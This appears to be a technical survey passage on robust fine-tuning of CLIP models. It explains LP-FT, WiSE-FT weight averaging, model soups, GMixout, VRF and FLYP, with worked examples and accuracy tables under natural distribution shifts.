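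On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images almost 90% as far as those of reference images. The theory correctly predicts that they move less, but the gap is much smaller than in the linear model, where features outside the training directions do not move at all. Real shifted images are never completely outside those directions, since a brown bear, for example, shares most of its visual patterns with a black bear. The roughly twentyfold reduction in movement under LP-FT is more impressive, although a lower learning rate in the second stage could account for some of it.

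### What LP-FT adds for CLIP

The embeddings of a CLIP model's class captions already form a head, so the model does not need a random one. Kumar and colleagues suggest starting from this zero-shot classifier, as Wortsman and colleagues did. It is like the head of 2.5 in the worked example, close enough to the ideal that fine-tuning causes little distortion.

Results for ViT-B/16 from the different papers give a rough idea of what each starting point is worth (accuracy in %):

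| Method | ImageNet | Four natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot model | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Fine-tuning from a random head, Kumar and colleagues | 81.7 | 48.1 |
| Fine-tuning from the zero-shot head, Wortsman and colleagues | 81.3 | 54.9 |
| Linear probe, Kumar and colleagues | 79.7 | 58.1 |
| LP-FT, Kumar and colleagues | 81.7 | 60.6 |

Replacing the random head with the zero-shot head recovers about 7 of the 12.5 points that separate plain fine-tuning from LP-FT. The remaining gap of almost 6 points may still overstate LP-FT's advantage, because the plain fine-tuning baseline in the 2025 *StarFT* paper reached 59.1% on the same shifts, only 1.5 points less than LP-FT.

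The training settings also favoured LP-FT. On ImageNet, its second stage ran for 5 epochs at learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001, while plain fine-tuning ran for 10 epochs at rates between 0.0001 and 0.001. Wortsman and colleagues found that a higher learning rate can lower CLIP's accuracy under distribution shift by 8 percentage points, so some of LP-FT's advantage probably comes from its lower learning rates. Kumar and colleagues report that their comparisons were not particularly sensitive to the learning rate, but they tried only three rates per method on ImageNet.

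The linear probe fits the training labels better than the zero-shot head, so the second stage can begin with smaller errors and therefore smaller gradients. The drawback is that the probe replaces class boundaries learned from varied captions with boundaries learned from ImageNet photographs. In the table, the probe is 1.4 points less accurate under shift than the zero-shot model, before the encoder has changed.

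Fine-tuning can also damage a model that starts with a good head. On ImageNet-RIB, CLIP models started with their text classifier or a head already trained on ImageNet, and their accuracy still collapsed under SGD, so a badly aligned head cannot explain the collapse. In the linear model, every layer takes infinitely small steps, which leaves out the oversized steps that SGD takes in a vision transformer's first layer.

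### Later theory of LP-FT

Later work has asked how much the features ought to move. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, start from the errors that remain when the second stage begins. They define the "energy" of fine-tuning as the average distance between the correct label and the predicted probabilities at that point:

$$E = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e_y - p_0 \rVert$$

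Here e_y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and p₀ contains the predicted probabilities. Under some approximations, the average movement of the features is at most a constant times E. If the probe classifies every training image correctly and with near certainty, the features hardly move during fine-tuning. That is ideal if they already suit the task, but otherwise it prevents them from improving.

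Ren and colleagues therefore recommend ending the probe before it converges. In their example, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on STL-10 reached its best validation accuracy on clean images after a probe of intermediate length. If Kumar and colleagues' theory holds, a shorter probe also makes fine-tuning distort the pretrained features more, so the best length for clean images may be too short for robustness.

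Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found that the size of the head matters too, and not just its accuracy. They used the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network's training by treating its outputs as a linear function of small weight changes. After one pass through the data with learning rate η, the features φ of an input x change by

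$$\phi^{\text{FT}}(x) - \phi_0(x) = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Theta^{\phi}(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i$$

Here V₀ is the head at the start of fine-tuning, and δᵢ is the error on training example i. The kernel Θ measures how strongly training on example i affects the features of x. If the features are linear and x is orthogonal to every training input, the kernel is zero and the features of x do not change, as in the linear model.

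Doubling the head's weights doubles how much the features change for a given error, but quadruples the resulting change in the outputs, because the same weights also convert features into outputs. A network with larger head weights can therefore correct its outputs while changing its features less. Linear probing makes these weights very large. On one language dataset, it raised the head's norm from 0.95 to 24.8, while plain fine-tuning left it at 0.96. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the heads by hand, larger heads led to smaller feature changes in almost every case.

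A large head also makes a model overconfident. On another dataset, the worst gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 64 percentage points after LP-FT and 53 after plain fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant chosen on validation data, reduced LP-FT's gap to 14 without changing which classes it predicted. All these experiments used a language model, RoBERTa, and the theory covers only a single pass of training. The result could plausibly extend to CLIP's image encoder, but this evidence doesn't establish that.

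*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to make the head arbitrarily large. In the simple linear networks it analyses, a very large head at the start of fine-tuning keeps the features nearly fixed, but the solution no longer favours the features that pretraining found useful. The paper finds that a smaller initial scale in the early layers lets a network both reuse and refine its features. Unlike in LP-FT, the networks output zero at the start of fine-tuning, and the theory covers accuracy on the new task, not accuracy under shift.

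*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) challenges LP-FT most directly. It studies a task that needs one feature the pretrained network lacks. During the linear probe, the head uses the existing features to compensate for the missing one, so it learns the wrong weights for them. Once the second stage begins to learn the new feature, the head has to readjust and the old features change along with it, so on this task LP-FT only delays the distortion.

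In their simulation, a network with 20 pretrained features had to learn one more from 4,000 examples. LP-FT did well for the first epochs and then got worse. Its features ended up about as distorted as those of plain fine-tuning. Training the head much faster than the features avoided nearly all the distortion, because the head could keep readjusting while the features barely moved. Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights also worked well. In the worked example above, a much faster head would give the same result as LP-FT, because no feature is missing in that example.

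On images, however, Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT did better than either a higher learning rate for the head or an explicit penalty. They tested this on one dataset, Living-17, where a linear probe already reaches 96.5%, so the pretrained features were probably almost complete. LP-FT looks safest when the features are almost complete, which is closer to the case for CLIP on ImageNet than for CLIP on satellite images.

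### What the theory implies for corruptions

Kumar and colleagues tested ten shifts, none of which was a synthetic corruption, so what follows is an inference from the worked example, not their result. The theory predicts a loss under shift because the directions missing from the training data carry information about the label. Sketches fit this description because their outlines help identify the object, but random noise doesn't because it carries no information about the label.

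Suppose y in the worked example is noise, so that the correct output depends only on x. The fine-tuned network responds to y with a weight of 0.94 and the LP-FT network with a weight of 2. The weaker response is now an advantage:

| Test case | Correct output | Fine-tuned network | LP-FT network |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 1, and y carries information | 4 | 2.94 (error 1.06) | 4 (no error) |
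| x = 1, y = 1, and y is noise | 2 | 2.94 (error 0.94) | 4 (error 2) |
| x fades from 1 to 0.5, y = 0 | 2 | 1 (error 1) | 1 (error 1) |

The first two rows have the same input and differ only in what y means. LP-FT makes no error in one case and more than twice the error of plain fine-tuning in the other. The third row is a crude version of reduced contrast, which weakens a signal the network has trained on. Both networks give x the same weight, so the change harms both equally.

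The theorem does not apply to the noisy case, because it assumes that the pretrained features are nearly ideal for the shifted data. If y is noise, the ideal feature ignores it, so a pretrained feature that weights x and y equally is not close to ideal. CLIP's features may also be far from ideal for corrupted images. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-C is unremarkable for a model with its clean accuracy, so its features probably have less robustness to noise and blur for fine-tuning to destroy.

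ImageNet-C also violates the assumption that the shifted data are far from the training data. Its images are corrupted copies of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it is more like ImageNetV2, where plain fine-tuning beat the linear probe. This similarity is consistent with the published checkpoints' large gains on ImageNet-C, but it does not explain why those models became slightly more fragile relative to their clean accuracy.

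The example doesn't imply that fine-tuning protects against noise. The weight of 0.94 results from starting the head at zero, and a head that started above 2.83 would end with a stronger response to y than LP-FT's. Real noise also has components in the directions that training covers, and a deep network can amplify them in ways that a linear one cannot. Fragility may also have other causes, such as simplicity bias (a preference for the simplest features that fit the labels), which *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) considers alongside distortion. Whether LP-FT helps on corrupted images therefore has to be measured, and its success on sketches and renditions is weak evidence either way.

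## How does averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights work?

WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning) fine-tunes a CLIP model as usual, then averages each weight with the corresponding weight of the zero-shot model. With ViT-L/14@336px, an equal average scores 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the five natural shifts, compared with 86.2% and 68.6% for plain fine-tuning. Much of the gain seems to come from the two models making different mistakes. Researchers understand less well why averaging a deep network's weights works at all. The best mix for ImageNet differs from the best mix for shifted images, so the best mix for shifted images is hard to choose without shifted test data.

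### The two steps

Wortsman and colleagues start from the zero-shot weights θ₀, which include the encoder and the head built from class captions. The first step is ordinary fine-tuning, either of the whole model or of the head alone, and produces the weights θ₁. The second step is a weighted average:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The mixing coefficient α is 0 for the zero-shot model and 1 for the fine-tuned one. The averaged model is the same size as each original model, so running it takes no more compute. Trying a different α requires no further training.

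### With a frozen encoder, averaging weights means averaging outputs

A linear probe leaves the encoder g unchanged, so the two models differ only in their heads, W₀ and W₁. For an image x, the averaged model's class scores are

$$g(x)^\top\left[(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\right] = (1-\alpha)\,g(x)^\top W_0 + \alpha\, g(x)^\top W_1$$

The right-hand side is the weighted average of the two models' scores, so in this case WiSE-FT is exactly equivalent to an output ensemble, the older method of running several models and averaging their outputs.

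An invented example with two classes shows what this does when the models disagree. Each cell gives the scores for "lemon" and "orange":

| Image | Zero-shot model | Fine-tuned model | Average at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch of a lemon | 5 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 3 |
| Photograph of an orange | 3.5 and 3 | 1 and 5 | 2.25 and 4 |

Each model gets one image wrong, but the average gets both right. For the sketch, the zero-shot model favours "lemon" by 3 and the fine-tuned model favours "orange" by 1, so the average favours "lemon". For the photograph, the fine-tuned model is right and has the larger margin, so the average is right again. Averaging therefore helps when each model has large margins where it is right and small ones where it is wrong.

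The scale of the scores matters too. Multiplying all the fine-tuned model's scores by 4 would not change any of its own predictions, but the averages for the sketch would become 8.5 and 9, and the ensemble would wrongly predict "orange".

### Results on natural shifts

Wortsman and colleagues tested 21 values of α. These are some of their results for end-to-end fine-tuning (accuracy in %):

| α | ViT-L/14@336px, ImageNet | ViT-L/14@336px, five shifts | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, five shifts |
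|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.3 | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 63.0 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 74.1 | 82.6 | 59.8 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 81.3 | 53.8 |

At α = 0.5, both averaged models beat their zero-shot and fine-tuned versions on ImageNet and on each of the five shifts. This is much better than a compromise between the two. Choosing at random between the large zero-shot and fine-tuned models for each image would give about 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifts.

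On ImageNetV2, the averaged model recovers only part of the effective robustness that fine-tuning removes. According to the line fitted by Andreassen and colleagues, an ordinary model with 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet should reach 77.7% on ImageNetV2. The averaged model reaches 79.5%, so its effective robustness is 1.8 points, compared with 5.8 for the zero-shot model and about zero for the fine-tuned model.

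The gain is smaller with a frozen encoder. An equal average of the zero-shot head and the linear probe raises accuracy on the shifts from 72.6% to 75.9% but lowers ImageNet accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%.

Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights equally also improved accuracy on the ordinary test sets of seven fine-tuning datasets, including ImageNet, food, textures and cars, by 0.6 to 2.8 points over plain fine-tuning. On FMoW's shifted satellite images, averaging raised accuracy in the worst region from 46.0% to 49.5%.

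All of these shifts are natural. Wortsman and colleagues exclude synthetic shifts because they consider natural ones more representative of the real world, and their appendices contain no tests on synthetic corruptions either.

### Why the weights can be averaged

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that doesn't work. For example, consider a network with weights (v, b) that outputs v·b·x for an input x. The weights (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both give the output 2x, but their average is (0, 0), which gives 0 for every input. Averaging two large networks trained from different random starting points causes a similar problem, and the result is no more accurate than random guessing.

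Weights that are close together are safer to average. The weights (2, 1) and (2.2, 0.9) give 2x and 1.98x, and their average gives 1.995x. Fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and may stay close enough to them for the same reason. If the model's output f is a linear function of the weights between θ₀ and θ₁, then

$$f(\theta_\alpha) = f(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_0)^\top(\theta_1-\theta_0) = (1-\alpha)\,f(\theta_0) + \alpha\, f(\theta_1)$$

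and averaging all the weights is again the same as averaging outputs.

Real networks are only approximately linear in this sense, but the two methods give similar results. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024) compared them on ViT-B/16 in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*. Averaging weights gave 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 60.6% on the five shifts, compared with 82.2% and 60.2% for averaging predicted probabilities. Averaging probabilities takes twice the computation because both models have to run.

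Linear mode connectivity means that accuracy stays high along the straight line between two sets of weights. Neyshabur and colleagues observed it between two fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model, and Wortsman and colleagues later found something similar between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. On ImageNet and all five shifts, accuracy at every α was at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of the two models' accuracies. Wortsman and colleagues do not explain why accuracy follows this pattern or how errors on ImageNet relate to errors under shift.

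### Why the average is more robust

Linear mode connectivity explains why averaging does no harm, but the gain has to come from differences between the models. The clearest evidence comes from combining CLIP with a network that shares none of its weights. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP and an EfficientNet-B6, a convolutional network that scores 86.5% on ImageNet and 62.3% on the five shifts. The equally weighted ensemble scored 86.2% on ImageNet and 75.9% on the shifts, where CLIP alone scored 73.4%. A robust model can therefore improve a very different one, and the closeness of the weights in WiSE-FT mainly reduces the compute needed to combine the models.

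Wortsman and colleagues also checked whether each model has a larger margin between its top two class scores where it is stronger, as in the example of the lemon and the orange. The zero-shot model had the larger margin on shifted images, and the fine-tuned model did on ImageNet. On the natural shifts other than ImageNetV2, when the two models disagreed, the ensemble's prediction matched the zero-shot model's more often than the fine-tuned model's. These tests compared the zero-shot head with a linear probe, so they are weaker evidence about models whose encoders have also changed.

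The averaged model can also classify an image correctly when both the pretrained and fine-tuned models get it wrong. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, found many such images in each of the five shifted test sets. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, these images outnumbered WiSE-FT's net gain over the better of the two models, so without them there would have been no gain.

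Their example has three classes: dogs, cows and camels. The training photographs show black dogs indoors, cows with dotted fur on grass and brown camels on sand. One model relies on the animal's shape and the background, the other on its shape and fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass:

| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model that uses the fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
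| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first model predicts a cow and the second a camel, but the image shows a dog. Both models pick up the same evidence for a dog, while their evidence for other answers differs, so their average correctly predicts a dog.

Lin and colleagues call background and fur spurious features because their link to the class can break in new data. Their theory assumes that each spurious feature breaks with probability p under shift and then points to one of the three classes at random. If p is 0.6, a single feature points to the right class 60% of the time and to each wrong class 20% of the time. A model that used only three such features and took a vote among them, breaking ties at random, would be right about 70% of the time, because the wrong votes are often split between two classes. In this theory, having many different spurious features helps, contrary to the common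 advice to remove them.

The images that only the averaged model classifies correctly fit the theory well, as do the results of an experiment on digits with several misleading colours. It is harder to confirm which features CLIP relies on. The evidence is a set of heat maps showing which image regions influence each model's prediction. They suggest that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models use different features, but heat maps of selected images cannot establish how much of WiSE-FT's gain comes from more varied features.

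Lin and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model is highly overconfident on shifted images, while the zero-shot model is well calibrated. The zero-shot model can still have larger margins, because overconfidence compares a model's confidence with its own accuracy, while the margins compare one model with the other. The margin test also left the encoder frozen.

Lin and colleagues proposed BANG (balanced averaging) to stop an overconfident model from dominating the average. BANG makes the fine-tuned model less prone to overconfidence by training it with label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one, and MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. BANG improved on ordinary WiSE-FT by about 1.9 points on the five shifts.

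### Choosing the mixing coefficient

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. For both CLIP models in the results above, this value gives an average on the five shifts within half a point of the best possible.

Choosing α by ImageNet accuracy sacrifices more accuracy on the shifts. For ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy peaks at 82.6% when α is between 0.65 and 0.75, while accuracy on the shifts peaks at 63.5% when α is 0.4. At α = 0.7, accuracy on the shifts would be almost 3 points below its peak, but still about 7 points higher than without averaging.

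The best α also depends on the type of shift. With ViT-B/16, accuracy is highest at an α of 0.25 to 0.3 on ImageNet-A and 0.7 on ImageNetV2. This makes sense because fine-tuning alone lowers accuracy on ImageNet-A and raises it on ImageNetV2. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, by around 20 points in published checkpoints, so if averaging helps on corrupted images at all, the best α is probably higher than for sketches or renditions.

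An equal average is less suitable for some other models (accuracy in %):

| Model | ImageNet, fine-tuned | ImageNet, α = 0.5 | Five shifts, zero-shot | Five shifts, fine-tuned | Five shifts, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 88.2 | 86.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 | 78.4 |
| ViT-H/14 pretrained on JFT | 85.4 | 82.9 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 72.1 |
| BASIC-L | 87.5 | 87.9 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 83.4 |

ALIGN and the JFT model lose about 2 points on ImageNet. With α = 0.8, the JFT model avoids nearly all of that loss and scores 72.0% on the shifts, almost the same as at 0.5. BASIC-L, whose zero-shot version is already very accurate, ends up slightly worse on the shifts than before fine-tuning. Its best score on the shifts is 85.0%, with α between 0.1 and 0.2.

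Averaging can help even when the zero-shot model is weak. iWildCam is a collection of wildlife camera photographs, with a shifted test set from new locations. Models are usually scored by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. In Wortsman and colleagues' test, the zero-shot model scored 15.5 on the shifted set and the fine-tuned model 39.9, while an equal average of their weights scored 46.1. The average also scored 55.8 on the reference test set, compared with 52.1 for the fine-tuned model.

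### A different weight for each image

A single α applies to every image, although the zero-shot model is better on some and the fine-tuned model on others. Variance reduction fine-tuning (VRF), which Zhu and colleagues proposed, instead chooses a weight for each test image in three steps:

1. Collect the training images that the fine-tuned model classifies correctly and the zero-shot model does not, and store their features from the fine-tuned model. This is the zero-shot failure set.
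2. For a test image, compute the distance d from its features to the k-th nearest member of that set.
3. Average the two models' predicted probabilities, giving the fine-tuned model the weight

$$\omega(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(d(x)-a)/b}}$$

The constants a and b control where and how quickly the weight changes. Zhu and colleagues tune them on ordinary validation images, so the method needs no shifted data. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, the fine-tuned model's weight is 0.73 at a distance of 0.9, 0.5 at a distance of 1.5, and 0.30 at the largest possible distance, 2.

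The method rests on an observed pattern. Near the failure set, the fine-tuned model is much more accurate than the zero-shot one, and its advantage shrinks steadily with distance. Zhu and colleagues justify weighting the models accordingly by treating their errors as independent random noise. If the zero-shot model's errors have variance V₀ and the fine-tuned model's have V₁, the variance of the average is lowest when the fine-tuned model has the weight

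$$\frac{V_0}{V_0+V_1}$$

If the two models' errors are independent, a model with a third of the other's variance should get three quarters of the weight. Independence is a strong assumption because one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, but Zhu and colleagues also analyse correlated errors.

On ViT-B/16, VRF scored 82.3% on ImageNet and 61.8% on the five shifts. Under shift, it beat Zhu and colleagues' ordinary output ensemble by 1.6 points and their weight average by 1.2 points. But Wortsman and colleagues' WiSE-FT reached 82.4% and 61.9% with α = 0.6, starting from a fine-tuned model with almost the same scores. VRF's main benefit seems to be that it chooses a good balance without shifted data, more than that it improves accuracy. Its drawback is that it has to run both models on every image and then search for near neighbours.

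Zhu and colleagues also show that averaging works after LP-FT, which trains the head first. With ViT-B/16, it raised LP-FT's accuracy on the five shifts from 55.5% to 61.2%, slightly better than the 60.6% from averaging after plain fine-tuning. Averaging reduced LP-FT's advantage over plain fine-tuning from 1.8 points to 0.6.

### Model soups and GMixout

A model soup averages the weights of several fine-tuned models. Researchers usually fine-tune many times with different settings and keep the model that does best on validation images. *Model soups* (2022) showed that averaging several of these models often gives a better one, again with no extra computation when it runs.

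Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, use an existing formula to analyse such averages. For M models trained in the same way, the expected error under shift is roughly

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}$$

plus a term that grows as the models' weights move apart. Bias is the error that the models share on average, variance measures how much individual models scatter around that average, and covariance measures how far they err together. If the variance is 1 and the covariance 0.5, averaging five models reduces these two terms from 1 to 0.6.

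Averaging fine-tuned models doesn't reduce the bias, though. A soup's members are all fine-tuned on the same data, so they probably share much of the damage from that training. WiSE-FT mixes in the pretrained model, which never had that training, and this may explain why it gains more than a soup does under natural shift.

A soup of five models also needs five training runs. GMixout, the method that Aminbeidokhti and colleagues propose, tries to get a similar benefit from one run. It builds on Mixout, a technique from language models that resets a random selection of weights to their pretrained values at every training step and updates only the others. GMixout makes three changes:

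- It keeps the same random selection for many steps, for example 100, so that the successive versions of the model differ more from one another.
- It resets weights to a moving reference point instead of the pretrained values. After each stretch of training, the new reference point is halfway between the old one and the newly trained weights.
- It updates only about 10% of the weights at a time, which saves memory.

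The halfway step resembles WiSE-FT with α = 0.5, repeated throughout training, but it isn't enough without GMixout's random selection of weights. When Aminbeidokhti and colleagues fine-tuned on DomainNet's sketches and tested on its photographs, paintings and clip art, GMixout scored 75.3%, zero-shot CLIP scored 72.8%, and GMixout without the random selection scored 68.3%.

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues did not include WiSE-FT in their main comparisons, but results from the different papers allow a rough one. All of these are for ViT-B/16, with the average taken over the four natural shifts other than ObjectNet (accuracy in %):

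| Method | ImageNet | Four natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, Wortsman and colleagues | 81.3 | 54.9 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.7 | 82.6 | 62.1 |
| VRF | 82.3 | 63.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues | 83.7 | 56.5 |
| Soup of five models | 84.4 | 60.0 |
| GMixout | 82.8 | 60.7 |

WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 is the most accurate under natural shift, though it is the oldest and simplest of these methods. The soup is almost 3 points better on ImageNet, partly because its members came from a recipe with higher ImageNet accuracy. GMixout's advantage on ImageNet is also small. A baseline that trains one fixed random selection of weights reached 60.5% on the same four shifts, so most of GMixout's robustness there may come from updating few weights at a time.

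GMixout looks more useful on iWildCam, where it scored 38.4 on the shifted test set, compared with 37.6 for the soup, 36.4 for plain fine-tuning and 32.9 for ordinary Mixout. Pulling a model back to its pretrained weights throughout training can therefore hurt when those weights suit the task poorly, even though averaging once at the end helped in Wortsman and colleagues' experiment.

### Averaging after a severe collapse

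WiSE-FT cannot fully restore robustness when fine-tuning has severely reduced it. On ImageNet-RIB, where Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned models on small datasets with SGD, WiSE-FT roughly halved the robustness loss for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The mRI rose from −38.0 to −18.1 for the version already fine-tuned on ImageNet, and from −31.2 to −14.4 for the zero-shot version. A model soup that also included two models trained with penalties against forgetting did slightly better, at −16.0 and −11.3.

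A smaller α could reduce the loss further. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, so its mRI is zero by definition, but it has learned nothing from the new data. Because mRI does not count accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset, choosing α by mRI would favour models that barely adapt. It would also require labelled test images from the same shifts that the model is supposed to handle without having seen them.

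For OpenAI's ResNet-50, averaging made matters worse. Plain fine-tuning gave an mRI of −24.1, WiSE-FT −29.1 and the soup −35.1, so the averaged models were less accurate on the other datasets than either the pretrained or the fine-tuned one. Two CLIP ResNets trained on less data showed the same pattern, with smaller drops. Averaging does not harm all convolutional networks, since WiSE-FT turned a loss of 5.2 points into a gain of 1.2 for a supervised ResNet-50. The cause is unclear, but these results show that averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights is not always safe.

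## What does fine-tuning with the contrastive loss change?

FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") fine-tunes both the image and text encoders of a CLIP model with the contrastive loss used in pretraining. In the original 2022 tests with ViT-B/16, it scored 60.2% on the five natural shifts, against 54.8% for plain fine-tuning, and also did slightly better on ImageNet. Later papers reproduce FLYP's accuracy, but its advantage is sometimes much smaller because their plain fine-tuning scores higher. FLYP also makes the model worse at recognising classes outside the fine-tuning set. Two newer methods, StarFT and DiVE, add loss terms that keep the model close to its zero-shot version, and each gains about 4 more points under shift.

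### One training step

Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, continue CLIP's pretraining on labelled images. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of N labelled images and turn each label into a caption. For ImageNet, the method picks at random from 80 phrasings, such as "a photo of a lemon" or "a painting of a lemon".
2. Run the image encoder on the images and the text encoder on the captions, and scale every embedding to length 1.
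3. Compute a score for every image with every caption. The score is their cosine similarity divided by a temperature τ, a small number that spreads the scores out.
4. Compute the contrastive loss and use its gradient to update both encoders.

With g for the image encoder, h for the text encoder and bars for embeddings of length 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}} + \ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}}}\right), \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{\bar g(x_i)\cdot \bar h(t_j)}{\tau}$$

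The first logarithm measures how well the model picks out image i's caption from all the captions in the batch. The second measures how well it picks out caption i's image from all the images.

After training, the model classifies images as a zero-shot model does, without a separate classification head, but it embeds the class captions with the fine-tuned text encoder. Plain fine-tuning instead compares each image with all 1,000 ImageNet classes at every step and does not update the text encoder.

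### When two images share a class

The loss counts every other caption in the batch as wrong for an image, even a caption for the same class. Take an invented batch of two lemon photographs and one orange photograph, with these scores:

| | Caption 1, "a photo of a lemon" | Caption 2, "a photo of a lemon" | Caption 3, "a photo of an orange" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon photograph 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Lemon photograph 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
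| Orange photograph | 1 | 1 | 4 |

For the first lemon photograph, caption 1 gets a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁴ + e¹) = 0.49. This can never exceed 0.5, however well the model recognises lemons, because caption 2 has the same text. The gradient pushes the photograph's score with caption 1 up with a strength of 0.51 and its score with caption 2 down with a strength of 0.49. Because the captions are identical, these effects nearly cancel, leaving a net pull of 0.02 towards "lemon", which equals the probability of "orange".

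Same-class pairs therefore do little harm in this half of the loss. When their captions are identical, this half has the same gradient as cross-entropy over the classes in the batch, with each class counted as often as it occurs. If the two lemon captions were worded differently, the loss would also add noise by pulling each photograph towards the wording of its own caption.

The other half of the loss compares the photographs with one another. For both captions, the first lemon photograph has a probability of 0.71 and the second 0.26, although the "correct" image for caption 2 is the second one. Together, the two captions lower the first photograph's score for "lemon" and raise the second's. The loss therefore evens out the scores of images in the same class, which cross-entropy does not do.

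Images in the same batch often share a class. If all 1,000 ImageNet classes were equally frequent, about 40% of the images in a batch of 512 would share a class with at least one other image. With two equally frequent classes, each image would share its class with about half the batch.

### The original results

Goyal and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method, using only clean validation images. They also applied WiSE-FT's weight averaging to each fine-tuned model and chose the mixing coefficient by clean validation accuracy. These are the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 (accuracy in %):

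| Method | ImageNet | Five shifts | ImageNet, averaged weights | Five shifts, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot model | 68.3 | 58.7 | – | – |
| Linear probe | 79.9 | 57.2 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 63.2 |

Without weight averaging, FLYP beats plain fine-tuning by 5.4 points under shift but does no better than LP-FT, which trains the head first. Averaging reduces FLYP's lead over plain fine-tuning to 1.9 points and puts it 1.4 points ahead of LP-FT. FLYP and weight averaging therefore seem to provide some of the same accuracy gains, but combining them still gives the best results in the table on both measures.

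FLYP improves most over plain fine-tuning on ImageNet-A, by 10.3 points, and least on ImageNetV2, by 1.8. It is still 6.3 points below the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R and 1.9 below it on ImageNet-A. Its average across the five shifts is higher than the zero-shot model's only because it scores 11.1 points higher on ImageNetV2. On the other four shifts, it averages 57.0%, against 57.9% for the zero-shot model.

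Goyal and colleagues also tested two datasets from WILDS, a collection of real-world distribution shifts. On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, FLYP raised macro F1 from 48.1 to 52.2 on the reference test set and from 35.0 to 35.6 on new cameras, compared with plain fine-tuning. The gain on new cameras is well within the margin of error of 1.2. On the satellite images of FMoW, FLYP's accuracy in the worst region was 41.3%, compared with 39.2% for plain fine-tuning and 40.4% for LP-FT.

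With the larger ViT-L/14@336px and weight averaging, FLYP scored 59.9 in distribution and 46.0 under shift on iWildCam. This beat the leading entry at the time, a soup of more than 70 models, by 2.3 and 2.7 points, although the soup used a slightly different architecture. FLYP's score under shift is only about the same as the 46.1 that Wortsman and colleagues reported in 2021 for weight averaging after plain fine-tuning.

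FLYP also did well with very few labelled images. The table shows accuracy (in %) on two tasks with two classes each. In PatchCamelyon, the model classifies tissue images by whether they contain a tumour. In Rendered SST2, it classifies sentences shown as images as positive or negative.

| Method | PatchCamelyon, 4 shots | PatchCamelyon, 32 shots | Rendered SST2, 4 shots | Rendered SST2, 32 shots |
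|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot model | 56.5 | 56.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.1 | 75.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |
| LP-FT | 62.7 | 73.9 | 60.9 | 63.6 |
| FLYP | 66.9 | 76.4 | 61.3 | 68.0 |

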